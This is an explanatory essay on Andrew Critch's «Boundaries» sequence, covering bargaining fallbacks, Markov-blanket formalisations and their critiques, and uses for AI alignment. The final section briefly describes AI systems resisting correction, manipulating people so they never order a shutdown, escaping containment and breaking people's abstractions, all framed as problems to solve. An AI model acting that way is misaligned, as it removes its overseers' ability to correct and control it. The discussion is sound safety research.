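# Critch's «Boundaries»: respecting the boundaries of living systems as a basis for AI safety

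## What Critch means by a boundary, and its role in bargaining

A «boundary» is a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, as a membrane separates the inside of a cell from the fluid around it. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the concept in 2022 and writes the word in guillemets to mark this special sense. He argued that standard theories of rational agents describe what agents want but leave out the boundaries that keep them functioning, and that this gap matters for cooperation, ethics and the safety of powerful AI.

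Critch made the case on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI and rationality. On his index page for the *«Boundaries» Sequence* (2022), he planned four posts, on game theory, effective altruism, AI alignment and existential risk. Part 1 appeared in July 2022 and Part 2 in August. He split the third post into Part 3a (October) and Part 3b (December), and Chris Lakin, who later organised research on the idea, listed the resulting four posts in his *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023). Critch never published the post on existential risk, and his list of posts on the forum, which runs to March 2026, does not include it.

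### What counts as a boundary

Critch's examples of boundaries in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local computer network, the lasting separation of two social groups, and a national border. Each one divides an inside from an outside "physically or cognitively", and its location does not depend entirely on the system's own opinion. Critch speaks of living systems rather than agents to include a person who is not currently pursuing any goal, or a country whose government is divided. He says the concept is almost the same as the one in Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical treatment of the line between an agent and its world, except that Critch's boundaries can bend, open or shift over time.

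Some social norms exist to guard boundaries, but not every constraint or norm is a boundary in this sense. Critch imagines an employee, Alex, who wants to hug his boss in a culture where people do not touch each other without consent. The boss's personal space is the boundary, and asking permission is the protocol for crossing it. In another example, a woman follows a norm of not telling colleagues about her love life, and Critch treats the workplace as a living system that the norm shields from this information. In a third, a man keeps his violent thoughts about a friend to himself. Critch allows that the boundary may enclose either the violent part of the man's mind or everyone else.

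That last case fits the definition less well. A person's skin is easy to find, but the line around what colleagues may hear exists only because people follow the norm. If the line can enclose either side, it is also hard to say which living system it belongs to. Critch's later arguments rely on the claim that outsiders can observe boundaries, so they are more convincing for cells, homes and firewalls than for office etiquette.

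Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that science was not missing the idea of boundaries. He said it had long been central for biologists and philosophers who study autopoiesis, the way living things continually produce and maintain themselves. It was also central for the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues in active inference, a theory on which organisms perceive and act to keep their surroundings predictable. Kulveit agreed that the idea was rarer in economics and game theory. Critch accepted the references and replied that he had said the idea was missing only from fields that work with utility functions.

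Critch's account of boundaries was close to Friston's. By the time he wrote *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch had found a new book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston with a diagram nearly identical to his own, and he found the overlap encouraging. He disagreed with their claim that organisms minimise a single quantity, free energy, because he thinks many organisms settle for good enough. His main new contribution in 2022 was therefore the role he wanted boundaries to play in bargaining.

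### Why bargaining needs a fallback

Game theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number such that the agent chooses whatever has the highest number on average. The axioms behind this practice, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, don't fix the scale. Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, produces a function that describes the same agent making the same choices. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places but measure the same temperatures. An agent's preferences therefore don't determine which outcome is the zero, the point below which the agent is losing.

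The missing zero matters partly because game theorists can't predict how people will deal with each other without it. They usually predict an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. But when the same players meet repeatedly, or can talk and make commitments, results called the folk theorems show that a huge range of outcomes can be equilibria. Two neighbours who share a well might take equal turns, or one might take three days in four. Either pattern can last if each neighbour expects retaliation for breaking it.

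Bargaining theorists try to pick one outcome from the many. John Nash's solution, the best known, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Because the utility functions have no zero, Nash measures each gain from a disagreement point, which is the pair of utilities the parties fall back on if talks fail. Negotiators call each party's fallback its BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". If A's fallback is worth dA and B's is worth dB, the solution maximises (uA − dA)(uB − dB).

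Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide and each values every unit equally. If A takes x, the product of their gains is (x − dA)(10 − x − dB), which peaks where the two gains are equal, at x = (10 + dA − dB)/2. If both get nothing when talks fail, the fallbacks are (0, 0) and each party gets 5. Now suppose A could raid B's home if talks fail, and that A would lose 1 unit and B would lose 4 in the raid. The fallbacks become (−1, −4), so A gets 6.5 and B gets 3.5. A gains 1.5 units without carrying out the raid, even though A would lose by carrying it out.

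Critch points out that what happens to people after a failed negotiation depends on how they behaved during it. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business meeting, the other side may go to the police rather than simply go home. Yet Nash's solution and its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both treat the disagreement point as a constant. Nash himself wrote about this limitation in 1953, three years after he proposed the solution. He addressed it by having the players choose threats first, which then determine the disagreement point.

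Critch argues that a fallback stays constant only if something protects it from the negotiation, and that boundaries provide that protection. For many people, the protected place is their home. Norms such as "mind your own business" and "don't threaten to attack people" simplify bargaining everywhere else because they give each party a well-defined option of leaving and doing their own thing.

In the example above, Nash's formula lets A gain from the threat only when the raid would hurt B more than A. If a fence made A lose 4 from the raid and B lose 1, A would get 3.5 by making the threat and 5 by not making it. A fine of 3 units for raiding would bring the fallbacks to (−4, −4) and restore the even split. A boundary can therefore fix a disagreement point without being impassable, as long as crossing it would hurt the crosser at least as much as the other side.

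A rival answer, the "coco" (cooperative/competitive) solution of Kalai and Kalai, needs no fixed fallback. It first gives each player half of the largest total they could produce together. It then considers a contest in which each player tries to maximize their own payoff minus the other's, and has the loser compensate the winner. For A and B, the equal share is 5. A does best in the contest by raiding, which leaves A 3 ahead, and half of that lead passes from B to A. The result is again 6.5 for A and 3.5 for B. So the mathematics can handle a movable fallback if we count the power to hurt as a bargaining asset like any other. Whether that power should count is a question about norms, and I think this question is the better reason for wanting boundaries in the theory.

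Critch's stated objection to coco was instead that it assumes players can transfer utility to one another, which he thought required comparing one person's utility with another's. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, replied that this requires only money, or something like it, and stakes small enough that each player values every extra unit about equally. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that the most important games, such as superintelligences deciding what to do with the resources of the universe, don't meet these conditions. Wentworth guessed that the method would still work under weaker assumptions but had not checked. The 10-unit example relies on the same simplification, so its exact figures would not carry over to very large stakes. But Nash's product rule does not need transferable utility, and a worse fallback still pulls a player toward a worse deal.

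Critch proposes finding the disagreement point by asking what protections exist before the negotiation begins. The first question is whether a strong physical boundary separates the parties. If not, the second is whether a social convention protects the boundary. If there is no such convention, the third is whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing who would be stronger. If they would have, Critch suggests, they may in effect have already made the agreement.

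Fences and police change what A and B would each get without a deal, but a hypothetical promise does not. Because A already knows that it is the one who can raid, it needs some other reason to act as though that were still undecided.

Critch gives war as an example of a negotiation that is almost entirely about which boundaries an army has violated or might violate, and which will exist afterwards. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, suggested that fallbacks in such conflicts come in layers. When a bargain cannot go ahead without violating someone's boundary, the encounter escalates, and the parties can strike a new bargain from tighter, less comfortable boundaries, with a further level if that fails too. In the example, B might lose the yard and bargain again from behind the front door. In Nesov's picture, a boundary sets the disagreement point for only one round, and a full theory would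 also have to cover how the rounds connect.

### Boundaries in effective altruism

Critch applied the idea to social life before having such a theory. In Part 2 he argued that several habits of effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, come from a tendency to overlook the boundaries of social systems. He thought some of these habits were good and others bad. He credited the movement with widening people's sense of what they are responsible for, but also connected this expansiveness with burnout, workplace romances between people of unequal power, and abrasiveness towards outsiders.

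The post's most useful idea is the niche. People are competent in some areas and vulnerable in others, and a good job gives them work that they do well and that won't harm them if something goes wrong. In Part 3a, Critch defines a niche more generally as surroundings hospitable enough for a living system to survive.

In Part 2, Critch also says he thinks a "pivotal act", a drastic step by which a single group makes the world safe, would violate a great many boundaries. He thinks AI companies resist calls to take charge of the world's safety partly because they sense this, though lost profit would explain their resistance at least as well. Effective altruists choose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Critch suggests replacing tractability with "approachability", as a reminder that social systems have boundaries people must approach with care.

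### Would unlike agents converge on respecting boundaries?

Any reason for the stronger party to hold back would have to come from a conjecture in Part 3a, which Critch labels "speculation, but I think there's a theorem here". He supposes that standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge when living systems of almost any kind form colonies. Respect for boundaries would then be a Schelling point, an option that parties choose without discussion because each expects the others to choose it.

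The argument depends on outsiders being able to observe boundaries. Critch defines a boundary mathematically by the flow of information and causal influence between inside and outside, so different observers can in principle measure it and get the same answer. Preferences are harder to check. If B says that A's singing lowers B's utility by 4 units, A has only B's word for it, and B has a motive to exaggerate. But if A breaks down B's door, a passer-by who knows neither party's preferences can tell that something has crossed a boundary. Rules that everyone can check are easier to agree on and enforce, so boundaries would plausibly feature in many agreements. This doesn't determine what the agreements would say, however. For example, two strong states can both observe a weak neighbour's border and still agree to divide the country between them.

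Critch extended the conjecture to acausal trade in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who can never communicate but can reason about each other, such as civilisations too far apart to exchange signals. Critch argued that such parties would do better to work out generally acceptable norms than to seek individual trades, and that norms about boundaries are probably among the common ones. He defines respecting a boundary as approaching it in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch claims that people find a rule to copy each season's fashions shallower than "You should get my consent before entering my home" because only the second is about respecting a boundary. The corresponding norm for alien civilisations would be to obtain some form of consent before visiting Earth.

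Critch offers no proof and says he is leaving the hard argument for another time. He also warns that norms are not laws of physics, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms.

One reader asked why distant civilisations would bother with norms when they could merge their utility functions and maximise the result. Critch replies that agents who merge must still decide whether to add their utilities or multiply them, as Nash does, and what to do about a partner who has exaggerated its preferences to exploit the merger. He concludes that handling boundaries comes before handling utilities. In the 10-unit example, if A doubles every number in its utility function, a rule that maximises the sum gives A all 10 units, while a rule that maximises the product, with both fallbacks at zero, still gives each side 5. But the product rule is safe from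 exaggeration only because it measures gains from a disagreement point. A can still move that point by threatening a raid, and the rule itself can't prevent this.

A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* found the role of boundaries "somewhat plausible but far from clear" and noted that Critch had produced little compelling mathematics for it. The reviewer also observed that the usual reason to be nice to others is that they will be nice in return. This reason is weaker for an agent that others cannot threaten, and A is such an agent.

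*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* (2023), a LessWrong post by another author, tries to fill in the argument. Its main example is "angle shooting" in poker, where a player gains information by deception, for instance by pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount. If a table tolerates this, honest players leave for one that does not, and over time the honest tables win out, much as groups of cooperators can prosper in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This mechanism can work, but it relies on honest players being free to leave, so it assumes the protected fallback that the argument was supposed to establish.

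Critch's most developed attempt is *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He imagines asking members of every kind of intelligent civilisation whether stealing is good or bad, when they are all trying to give the most common answer and all know that they are. He defines stealing as violating another agent's "resource boundaries" without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Anything that maintains an internal structure needs some of its resources to stay in place, so the case against stealing is short and general. The case for stealing is hard to make, because a civilisation that endorsed it would put much of its effort into guarding everything from everyone. Critch expects the respondents to notice this imbalance, to expect the others to notice it, and so to converge on "bad".

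The argument is informal, and its conclusion is narrower than the 2022 conjecture. Critch distinguishes between recognising, endorsing and following a norm, so A could give the expected answer and still raid B. He also leaves stable predation and parasitism out of his definition because everyone involved expects them, so the definition might also exclude a raider who came every autumn.

A commenter on *Schelling Goodness* objected that a civilisation that lives by robbing its neighbours would think Critch's question about stealing lumped two things together. If he asked about them separately, the commenter argued, "stealing from the ingroup is bad" and "stealing from the outgroup is good" might both be natural answers. Critch had anticipated part of this in the essay, arguing that such a civilisation already accepts the norm against stealing among its own members and could see that wider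 circles of cooperation would need it too. That reply works if the robbers expect to join a wider circle, but it gives them no reason to stop if they are strong enough to do without one.

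## The formal definition and the dispute over Markov blankets

Critch conjectures that different kinds of agents would converge on respecting boundaries, which requires them to find the same boundaries. He tries to make that possible in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* by defining a living system as a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its inside, which he calls the viscera, from everything else. Some features of the boundary are active and direct influence outward, and others are passive and direct it inward. Together, the boundary and viscera make decisions that maintain all of these properties, including this one.

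### Splitting the world into four parts

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each state is a complete description of the world at one moment. He knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics.

He then splits the state into the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. (A no longer stands for a bargainer.) For a person standing at a front door, V includes her thoughts, A the movements of her hands and mouth, P the light and sound reaching her eyes and ears, and E the street outside. Every detail of the world must appear in exactly one of the four, but they don't have to be distinct regions of space.

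If the boundary were perfect, E would not directly affect V or A at the next moment, and V would not directly affect P or E. The street would change the woman's thoughts only through her senses, and her thoughts would change the street only through her actions. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two others in this way a Markov blanket. Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. Critch describes his boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket", directed because A and P are separate outward and inward channels, and approximate because real boundaries let some direct influence through.

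### Measuring leaks in bits

Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z). This is how much someone who already knows Z would learn about X, on average, by also learning Y. The unit is the bit, the amount a person learns from the result of a fair coin toss. He defines infiltration and exfiltration as

Infil = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil = Aggₜ I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

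Infiltration is what the environment reveals about the system's next inner state and next action, beyond what the system's own present state already reveals. Exfiltration is the same thing in the other direction, as when a scanner picks up a thought that the woman has not acted on. "Agg" stands for a way of combining the values from all time steps, such as the average or the maximum. The choice can matter a great deal, because an average can hide a single break-in. If one bit leaks in once in a million steps, the maximum is 1 but the average is one millionth.

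Suppose P and E are independent fair coins, tossed again at each step, and A never changes. The next V normally copies P, but with probability ε it copies E instead. It differs from P with probability ε/2, since a copy of E matches P half the time. Someone who knows only P therefore has h(ε/2) bits of uncertainty about the next V, where h(x) is the uncertainty about an event with probability x. Someone who also knows E is uncertain only when the two coins differ, which leaves h(ε)/2 bits. Infiltration is the difference, h(ε/2) − h(ε)/2. It is 0 when ε is 0, about 0.05 bits when ε is 0.1, and 1 bit when ε is 1 and the inside always copies the environment.

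These numbers measure bits of information, not harm. The infiltration would be the same whether the leaked coin toss was a neighbour's harmless secret or the trigger for a poison. A lie that the woman hears enters through P, so it adds nothing to the infiltration.

The result also depends on which possible histories of the world go into the calculation. If E always came up heads, infiltration would be zero even at ε = 1, because a coin that never varies carries no information. A constant leak of poison through a wall would therefore not register. Similarly, a system drifting through empty space may seem well sealed only because nothing ever tests its boundary. Critch defines his measures for any distribution over histories, so two observers who choose different distributions can get different answers about the same boundary.

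### Decisions that keep the system going

The formulas so far would fit many things that are not alive. Critch's last condition adds a decision rule r, which takes the current (V, A, P) and gives a probability for each possible next (V, A). The rule leaves out E, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero.

He suggests measuring a rule's error by, for example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities. With this measure, the smallest possible error at a given step equals that step's infiltration. In the coin example with ε = 0.1, the best rule predicts that V will copy P with 95% probability, and its error is the same 0.05 bits. The error measures only how accurately a rule predicts, so it can be small even for a rule that describes a reckless gambler.

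A rule fits a stretch of time if its total error over that stretch is small. Infiltration must therefore stay low, and the system's own choices must not make the rule stop working. If the woman walks into traffic and dies, the rule that described her decisions no longer describes anything. Critch therefore thinks of survival as the continued accuracy of one decision rule. The environment has a matching "situation rule", which predicts the next (P, E) from the present (A, P, E), and he says survival requires both rules to remain valid.

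A rock seems to pass this test too. Its surface separates its inside from the weather, and the rule "stay the same" predicts its behaviour for centuries. Only the word "decision" could exclude rocks, but Critch counts any function with the right inputs and outputs as a decision rule.

The rule helps with consent, which counting bits can't capture. Critch imagines two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule keeps operating and leads Bailey to open up, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it.

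### Cartesian frames, active inference and Garrabrant's comments

In Garrabrant's theory, a Cartesian frame is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and the resulting world in each cell. Critch describes his formalism as roughly a Cartesian frame that extends over time, with the agent divided into boundary and viscera.

In active inference, organisms minimise free energy, an upper limit on how surprising they find their observations. Critch objects that many organisms settle for good enough, and that organisms can bargain collectively to conserve energy and spend it on other goals. The second objection seems to treat free energy as physical energy. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues explain in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that it is a statistical quantity named by analogy with physics, so an organism could minimise it while burning plenty of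 food. Critch argues more convincingly that organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise. An animal that explores unfamiliar ground may often be surprised and still survive.

Garrabrant said he liked the post more than anything else he had read on LessWrong in the past year. He had been treating the separation between inside and outside as symmetric, and he realised from Critch's arrows how important a mistake this was. But he disagreed with several parts of the model.

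Garrabrant's main exchange with Critch was about how to divide the boundary into an active part, A, and a passive part, P. Garrabrant proposed that A be the smallest part containing all the information flowing from the viscera, and P the smallest part containing all the information flowing from the environment, so the two could overlap. Critch replied that he had only required each feature to be *primarily* controlled from one side. He suggested measuring each side's control over a feature with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant accepted that he had been responding to an old draft, but he still thought a clean split was unrealistic, since some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. During a handshake, for example, both people determine the pressure on each palm. The Shapley value would assign that pressure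 to one side, but it would still not be purely an action or purely a perception.

Garrabrant also objected to building the model from fixed physical nodes, and wanted to treat viscera and boundaries as features of the world instead. He admitted that his own newer theory, finite factored sets, could not yet handle the direction of information flow. He also disliked the model's single timeline. He thought that time is itself mostly a matter of screening off, with the present separating the past from the future, so a theory of boundaries should not simply assume time.

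Another commenter asked how the theory would handle a baby, which starts inside its mother and acquires boundaries gradually, or a dying person whose agency fades over years. Infiltration comes in degrees, so the measure can reflect these changes, but Critch gives no threshold at which a boundary begins or ends. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, avoids a threshold by giving every point in space a value from 0 to 1 for how well its surroundings separate inside from outside, though a rule against crossing boundaries would still need one.

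### The grasshopper that may jump either way

In November 2023 Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, published Sam Eisenstat's argument that Markov blankets can't represent the boundaries of agents. The argument uses a causal model of the world in which each node stands for the physical contents of a small region of space at one time. A Markov blanket is a set of these nodes. Suppose the world contains a grasshopper that will jump left or right depending on what it sees. A blanket that encloses both landing places includes empty air, while one that encloses only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be leaves out the grasshopper after it jumps.

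Waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps doesn't help, because a Markov blanket depends on a model's probabilities before the values are known. Once an observer knows every value, nothing remains to be learned, so any set of nodes counts as a blanket. A modeller could instead begin with a node for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but Demski pointed out that this modeller would already have identified the grasshopper and would no longer need the blanket to identify it.

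John Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. Independence is a relation between random variables, and a variable doesn't have to be a fixed node in a graph. It can be "the temperature at the grasshopper's surface", which the modeller computes from different regions of space depending on where the grasshopper has landed. Wentworth then raised an objection to his own argument. Anyone who knows which variables form the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is, so the simplest version of the theory is still incomplete. Demski didn't accept this objection, because knowing the temperature of a skin does not reveal where the skin is. He amended the title of his post to exempt non-causal blankets.

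Critch's definition is closer to Wentworth's version than to the one Demski criticized. His V, A, P and E are functions of the whole world state, so V can follow the grasshopper as it moves. The four together must account for the whole state, so they must also include the grasshopper's position. It can go in E, and a jump is then an action that changes the environment.

But Demski noted that variables a modeller defines on top of a causal graph don't automatically inherit its arrows, which Critch needs to tell actions from perceptions. Without arrows, the surface temperature might still screen the inside from the outside, but the model wouldn't show which way influence runs. A commenter suggested building a second, coarser causal model on top of the physical one, so that an intervention in either model corresponds to an intervention in the other. This could restore the direction of influence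 if someone can find a coarser model that works. According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied with Wentworth's answer but thought it raised many further questions.

### Choosing among too many blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues criticized more broadly how Friston and his followers use Markov blankets. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries in the world. Pearl blankets, named after Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept, are well established in statistics but do little to determine where an organism ends. Friston blankets could determine this, but only with assumptions that don't follow from the mathematics.

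Critch's boundaries are on the Friston side of this distinction, since his variables describe the world itself. He states many of his extra assumptions openly, including the causal arrows and the self-perpetuating decisions, but he doesn't supply a way to choose among the many possible splits. A hand, a person and a household might all meet his conditions approximately, and two observers who start from different splits will measure different things. The claim that anyone can check a boundary therefore holds only once the observers have agreed on a split.

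*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar point about agents in general, arguing that nearly all of them have many plausible boundaries and that important quantities can change depending on which boundary is chosen. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), the experimenter specifies the boundary. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) instead treats finding an agent as an optimisation problem. Outside influence must enter only through the boundary variables, and the description must be detailed enough to keep the distinctions the system uses to pursue its goals.

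*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents a more developed method. It accepts that blankets are far too common to pick out objects, since every element of a system has one at every moment. Its algorithm labels each element as inside, boundary or outside, and looks for the labelling that gives the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour. The labels can change over time, but no element can pass from inside to outside without being boundary on the way. Because labels can change, a boundary can move and an object can exchange matter with its surroundings.

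They tested the algorithm on 200 simulated runs of a burning fuse, with the flame travelling at varying speeds. In the best-scoring solutions, it labelled the moving flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. On a simulated Newton's cradle, an earlier method with fixed blankets picked out an object centred on the middle ball, whatever the motion. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on. Its second most common answer made the stationary balls the boundary between the object on one side and the environment on the other.

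So a blanket can follow a moving thing, as Wentworth expected. But the cradle can reasonably be divided in two ways, and the algorithm does not test whether an object makes decisions, so a flame counts as an object. In a simulation of a cell-like cluster of particles, the algorithm treated the membrane and nucleus as separate objects and gave the membrane a new label when its shape changed. Beck and Ramstead say their labels are useful for prediction and have no metaphysical significance. That standard is reasonable for physics, but someone who wants to protect the cell needs to know whether the reshaped membrane still belongs to the same cell.

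*Unsupervised agent discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) looks specifically for agents. Zarncke's program groups variables that carry information about each other, then tests whether each group has a blanket that leaks no more than a small amount of information. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. In simulations, the program quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also grouped several solar panels into a single agent when they responded to sunlight in the same way. The program does not yet work on real-world data. The merging is also a serious problem for Critch's purposes, because people who interact are the ones who most need protection from each other.

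Zarncke used only observations, and interventions could remove some of these errors. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023) define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes the rock, which would stay where it is regardless of the effects. They also provide an algorithm for detecting agents from data, but it needs a set of variables to start with, so it can't determine by itself how to divide up raw physics.

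In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) proved that observation is not enough in general. The proof uses cellular automata, grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. Each cell has two layers. In one automaton nothing ever changes, while in the other the second layer moves one cell to the right at every step. If the second layer starts blank, the two automata produce the same history. Yet in the second automaton, a change to one object's second layer eventually reaches an identical object further to the right, which never happens in the first. Critch's formulas would give the same infiltration for both automata if every history in the calculation began with a blank second layer.

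Knowing which interventions have an effect is not enough either. Doubrovinski constructed another pair of automata in which changes to a moving pattern reach the same places, but one automaton transmits the changes intact and the other reduces each cell's content to a single bit. Telling the two automata apart requires measuring how much information an intervention transmits. Such measurements can also distinguish identical copies, like the solar panels, because a disturbance to one copy need not reach the other.

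Doubrovinski's counterpart to a Markov blanket is "autonomy". A region is autonomous if changes made inside it carry forward in full to some later region, while changes made just outside it have almost no effect there. This definition does not always single out an individual. Under a rule in which each cell takes the sum of its four neighbours modulo 2, every region of a given shape scores the same. Adding a membrane does not easily solve this, because random interventions break it open if it is an ordinary state of the cells, and if it is a permanent part of the rules, the enclosed regions are obvious without measuring information. Doubrovinski concludes that an informative example would need a membrane that the system repairs after damage, which is close to Critch's condition that a living system's decisions maintain its own boundary.

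## What respecting a boundary would require of an AI system

An AI system that could locate people's boundaries would still need rules for what it may do at them. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), Critch tries to show how such rules could help with eight open problems in AI alignment. He wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, because outsiders can often observe a boundary but can only infer preferences from behaviour. He therefore avoids writing that humans "prefer" others to respect a boundary.

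A commenter replied that preferences exist in the world like anything else, and that anyone could read them in the source code of a suitable program. The commenter granted that human preferences are usually hidden, probably because they lie inside a boundary, which makes the boundary easier to detect. That is a good reason for an AI system to check boundaries first when it doesn't know what people want, but it doesn't show that boundaries matter more than preferences.

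### Opening a boundary

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Critch divides this into two demands. The system must let people reach into its processing to shut it down, stop an action or rewrite its code. It must also leave people free to decide whether to correct it, without distorting what they see or think. Otherwise, a system that would obey any shutdown order could still persuade everyone never to give one. Critch credits Garrabrant with suggesting that he include this second demand.

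Critch sees a closely related problem in how human preferences change when a person opens up to outside influence. Rules such as Bayes' theorem determine how far a reasoner should shift beliefs in response to evidence, but nobody has a comparable rule for preferences. Asking people which rule they prefer would be circular, because their answers would depend on the preferences in question. Critch still doesn't want to freeze people's preferences. People who come to want similar things get along more easily, and he thinks societies hold together partly because beliefs and preferences "slosh around" between neighbours.

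Neighbouring cells in an embryo open channels called gap junctions. The biologist Michael Levin has studied how these channels let groups of cells cooperate and make decisions, and how they affect cancer. Critch hopes that an abstract account of when cells open, close and build boundaries would show when people should let others influence their minds. But a growing body also kills cells it no longer needs, such as those between the fingers. A rule that is good for the embryo may be terrible for a cell, so applying it to people would need a separate moral argument.

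Corrigibility also fits awkwardly with Critch's definition of a living system as one whose decisions keep its own decision-making going. A system that lets people switch it off will sometimes decide to let its decision-making stop. Critch says a solution to corrigibility would prescribe how and when an AI system should open its boundary, but he does not supply that prescription, which is the hard part of the problem.

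### Scoped consequentialism

A consequentialist agent chooses actions by their results. For many goals, such an agent has reason to resist correction and escape containment, which both get in the way of the result. Critch proposes "scoped consequentialism" instead. A scoped agent has a goal, the result it should achieve, and a scope, the part of the world it may consider and use to achieve that result. The scope limits what the agent may think about as well as what it may do. Critch takes the idea from the "scope of work" in job contracts.

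Critch's main example is an electrician who repairs a home. By default, the outside world affects the home mainly through the decisions of the person who lives there, so she acts as a boundary between the home and the electrician. When she asks for a repair, she opens that boundary for one purpose. The repair then becomes a boundary between the electrician and the rest of her life, because he is allowed to affect her life only by doing the work she agreed to. He may not sneak in and unplug her living-room heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault.

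Critch allows for small crossings. If an electrician fixing a customer's thermostat overhears her talking to her mother about a television series and makes a joke, she can laugh. But it would be wrong for him to hack the thermostat to send her mother emails from her account. Although he would be directly affecting only electrical equipment, the emails would not help to fix the thermostat. Critch says it would be wrong even if the email asked her mother to bring wire cutters for the job, because thermostats aren't supposed to send emails and electricians aren't supposed to use their customers' accounts.

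The wire cutters example is a difficult case for the claim that boundaries come before preferences. The email helps with the repair, and it may carry no more bits than the joke. A shared expectation about thermostats and email accounts rules it out, and an AI system would have to learn that expectation from people. Critch says only that research on natural boundaries could help to the extent that scopes are natural boundaries.

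Critch also warns against treating the scope as one more quantity to optimise within the goal, though he doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh the penalty for leaving the scope. If the electrician loses 100 points for entering uninvited, he will enter whenever he expects to gain 101. A strict scope prevents this, but it also keeps him outside when he sees smoke through the window.

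Critch treats the remaining problems more briefly:

- Mesa-optimizers are trained models that pursue goals of their own. Critch traces the danger to optimisers that break other people's abstractions, the simplified models with which people predict the effects of their choices. He counts this as a kind of boundary violation and wants respect for boundaries at every level of training.
- For containment, he would define the box around an AI system by the information that may flow through it, instead of relying on the system to stay inside because people want it to.
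- Mild optimisation means stopping when the work is good enough. "Enough" will usually mean enough to keep some living system functioning, such as enough food for a person, and "too much" will often mean violating a boundary.
- Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. Critch's definition already marks the part of the world to vary, the active boundary. If two identical twins are certain to make the same choice, he would draw one boundary around both for that decision.

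### Consent and boundary protocols

The two paramecia in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* cross each other's boundaries without violating them, because each opens up by its own decision rule. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Lakin defined a violation more simply, as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket. By that definition, a surgeon who cuts out a tumour violates the patient's boundary, since the scalpel bypasses her senses and changes her insides directly, and an AI system that prevented all violations would stop the operation.

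David Dalrymple (davidad), an AI safety researcher who wants to use boundaries as safety constraints, gave surgery as the standard example of why a theory needs boundary protocols. These are rules for when and how others may cross a boundary with the consent of the system it protects. Without them, he said, patients could not stop an overzealous protector from blocking the surgeon's scalpel. In the comments on his *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Lakin also accepted that the patient's consent removes the conflict, but added that in many other cases consent does not excuse a violation.

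The paramecia example doesn't fully cover surgery, because Bailey is still making decisions during the exchange of DNA and a patient under anaesthetic is not. The surgeon has to rely on consent she gave earlier, and someone has to judge what it covers if the surgeon finds a second tumour. A protocol would therefore need a record of past decisions and an interpretation of them, and Critch's formulas include neither. In 2024 davidad said that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols would be strictly superior to his own use of boundaries if it worked out, but that he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

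Protocols for how to treat people already exist in ordinary language. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* cites the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. Critch regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence and considers the report one of the clearest codes for how such an intelligence should treat people. A researcher who follows the report can talk to a hesitant volunteer and judge whether the volunteer has understood, but a formal protocol would have to define what counts as understanding.

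### When an action pierces a boundary

Davidad offered a more exact definition in the comments on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). He starts with a detailed model of the physical world and builds a simpler causal model on top of it. In the simpler model, the environment affects a person only through her boundary. He compares this model's predictions with those of the best rival model that uses the same variables but lets influences cross the boundary freely. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the simpler model's error larger, relative to the rival's, than it would have been without the action.

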